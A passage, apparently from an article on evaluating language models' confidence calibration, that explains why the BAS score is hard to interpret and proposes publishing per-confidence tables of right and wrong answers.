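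BAS is also the hardest of these scores to interpret. A reader who sees three errors in 60 confident answers knows what to expect from the next confident answer. But a BAS of 0.35 could come from a few errors made at near 100% confidence, as with the exaggerating Model C, or from mediocre confidence throughout, as with Model B. A low BAS is a reason to look at the confident errors themselves.

Researchers could avoid much of this choice by publishing a table of how many right and wrong answers a model gave at each confidence level. The table would often be short, because models tend to write only a few different numbers. Readers could use it to calculate every score in this comparison, with whatever threshold, penalty or cap suits their use.
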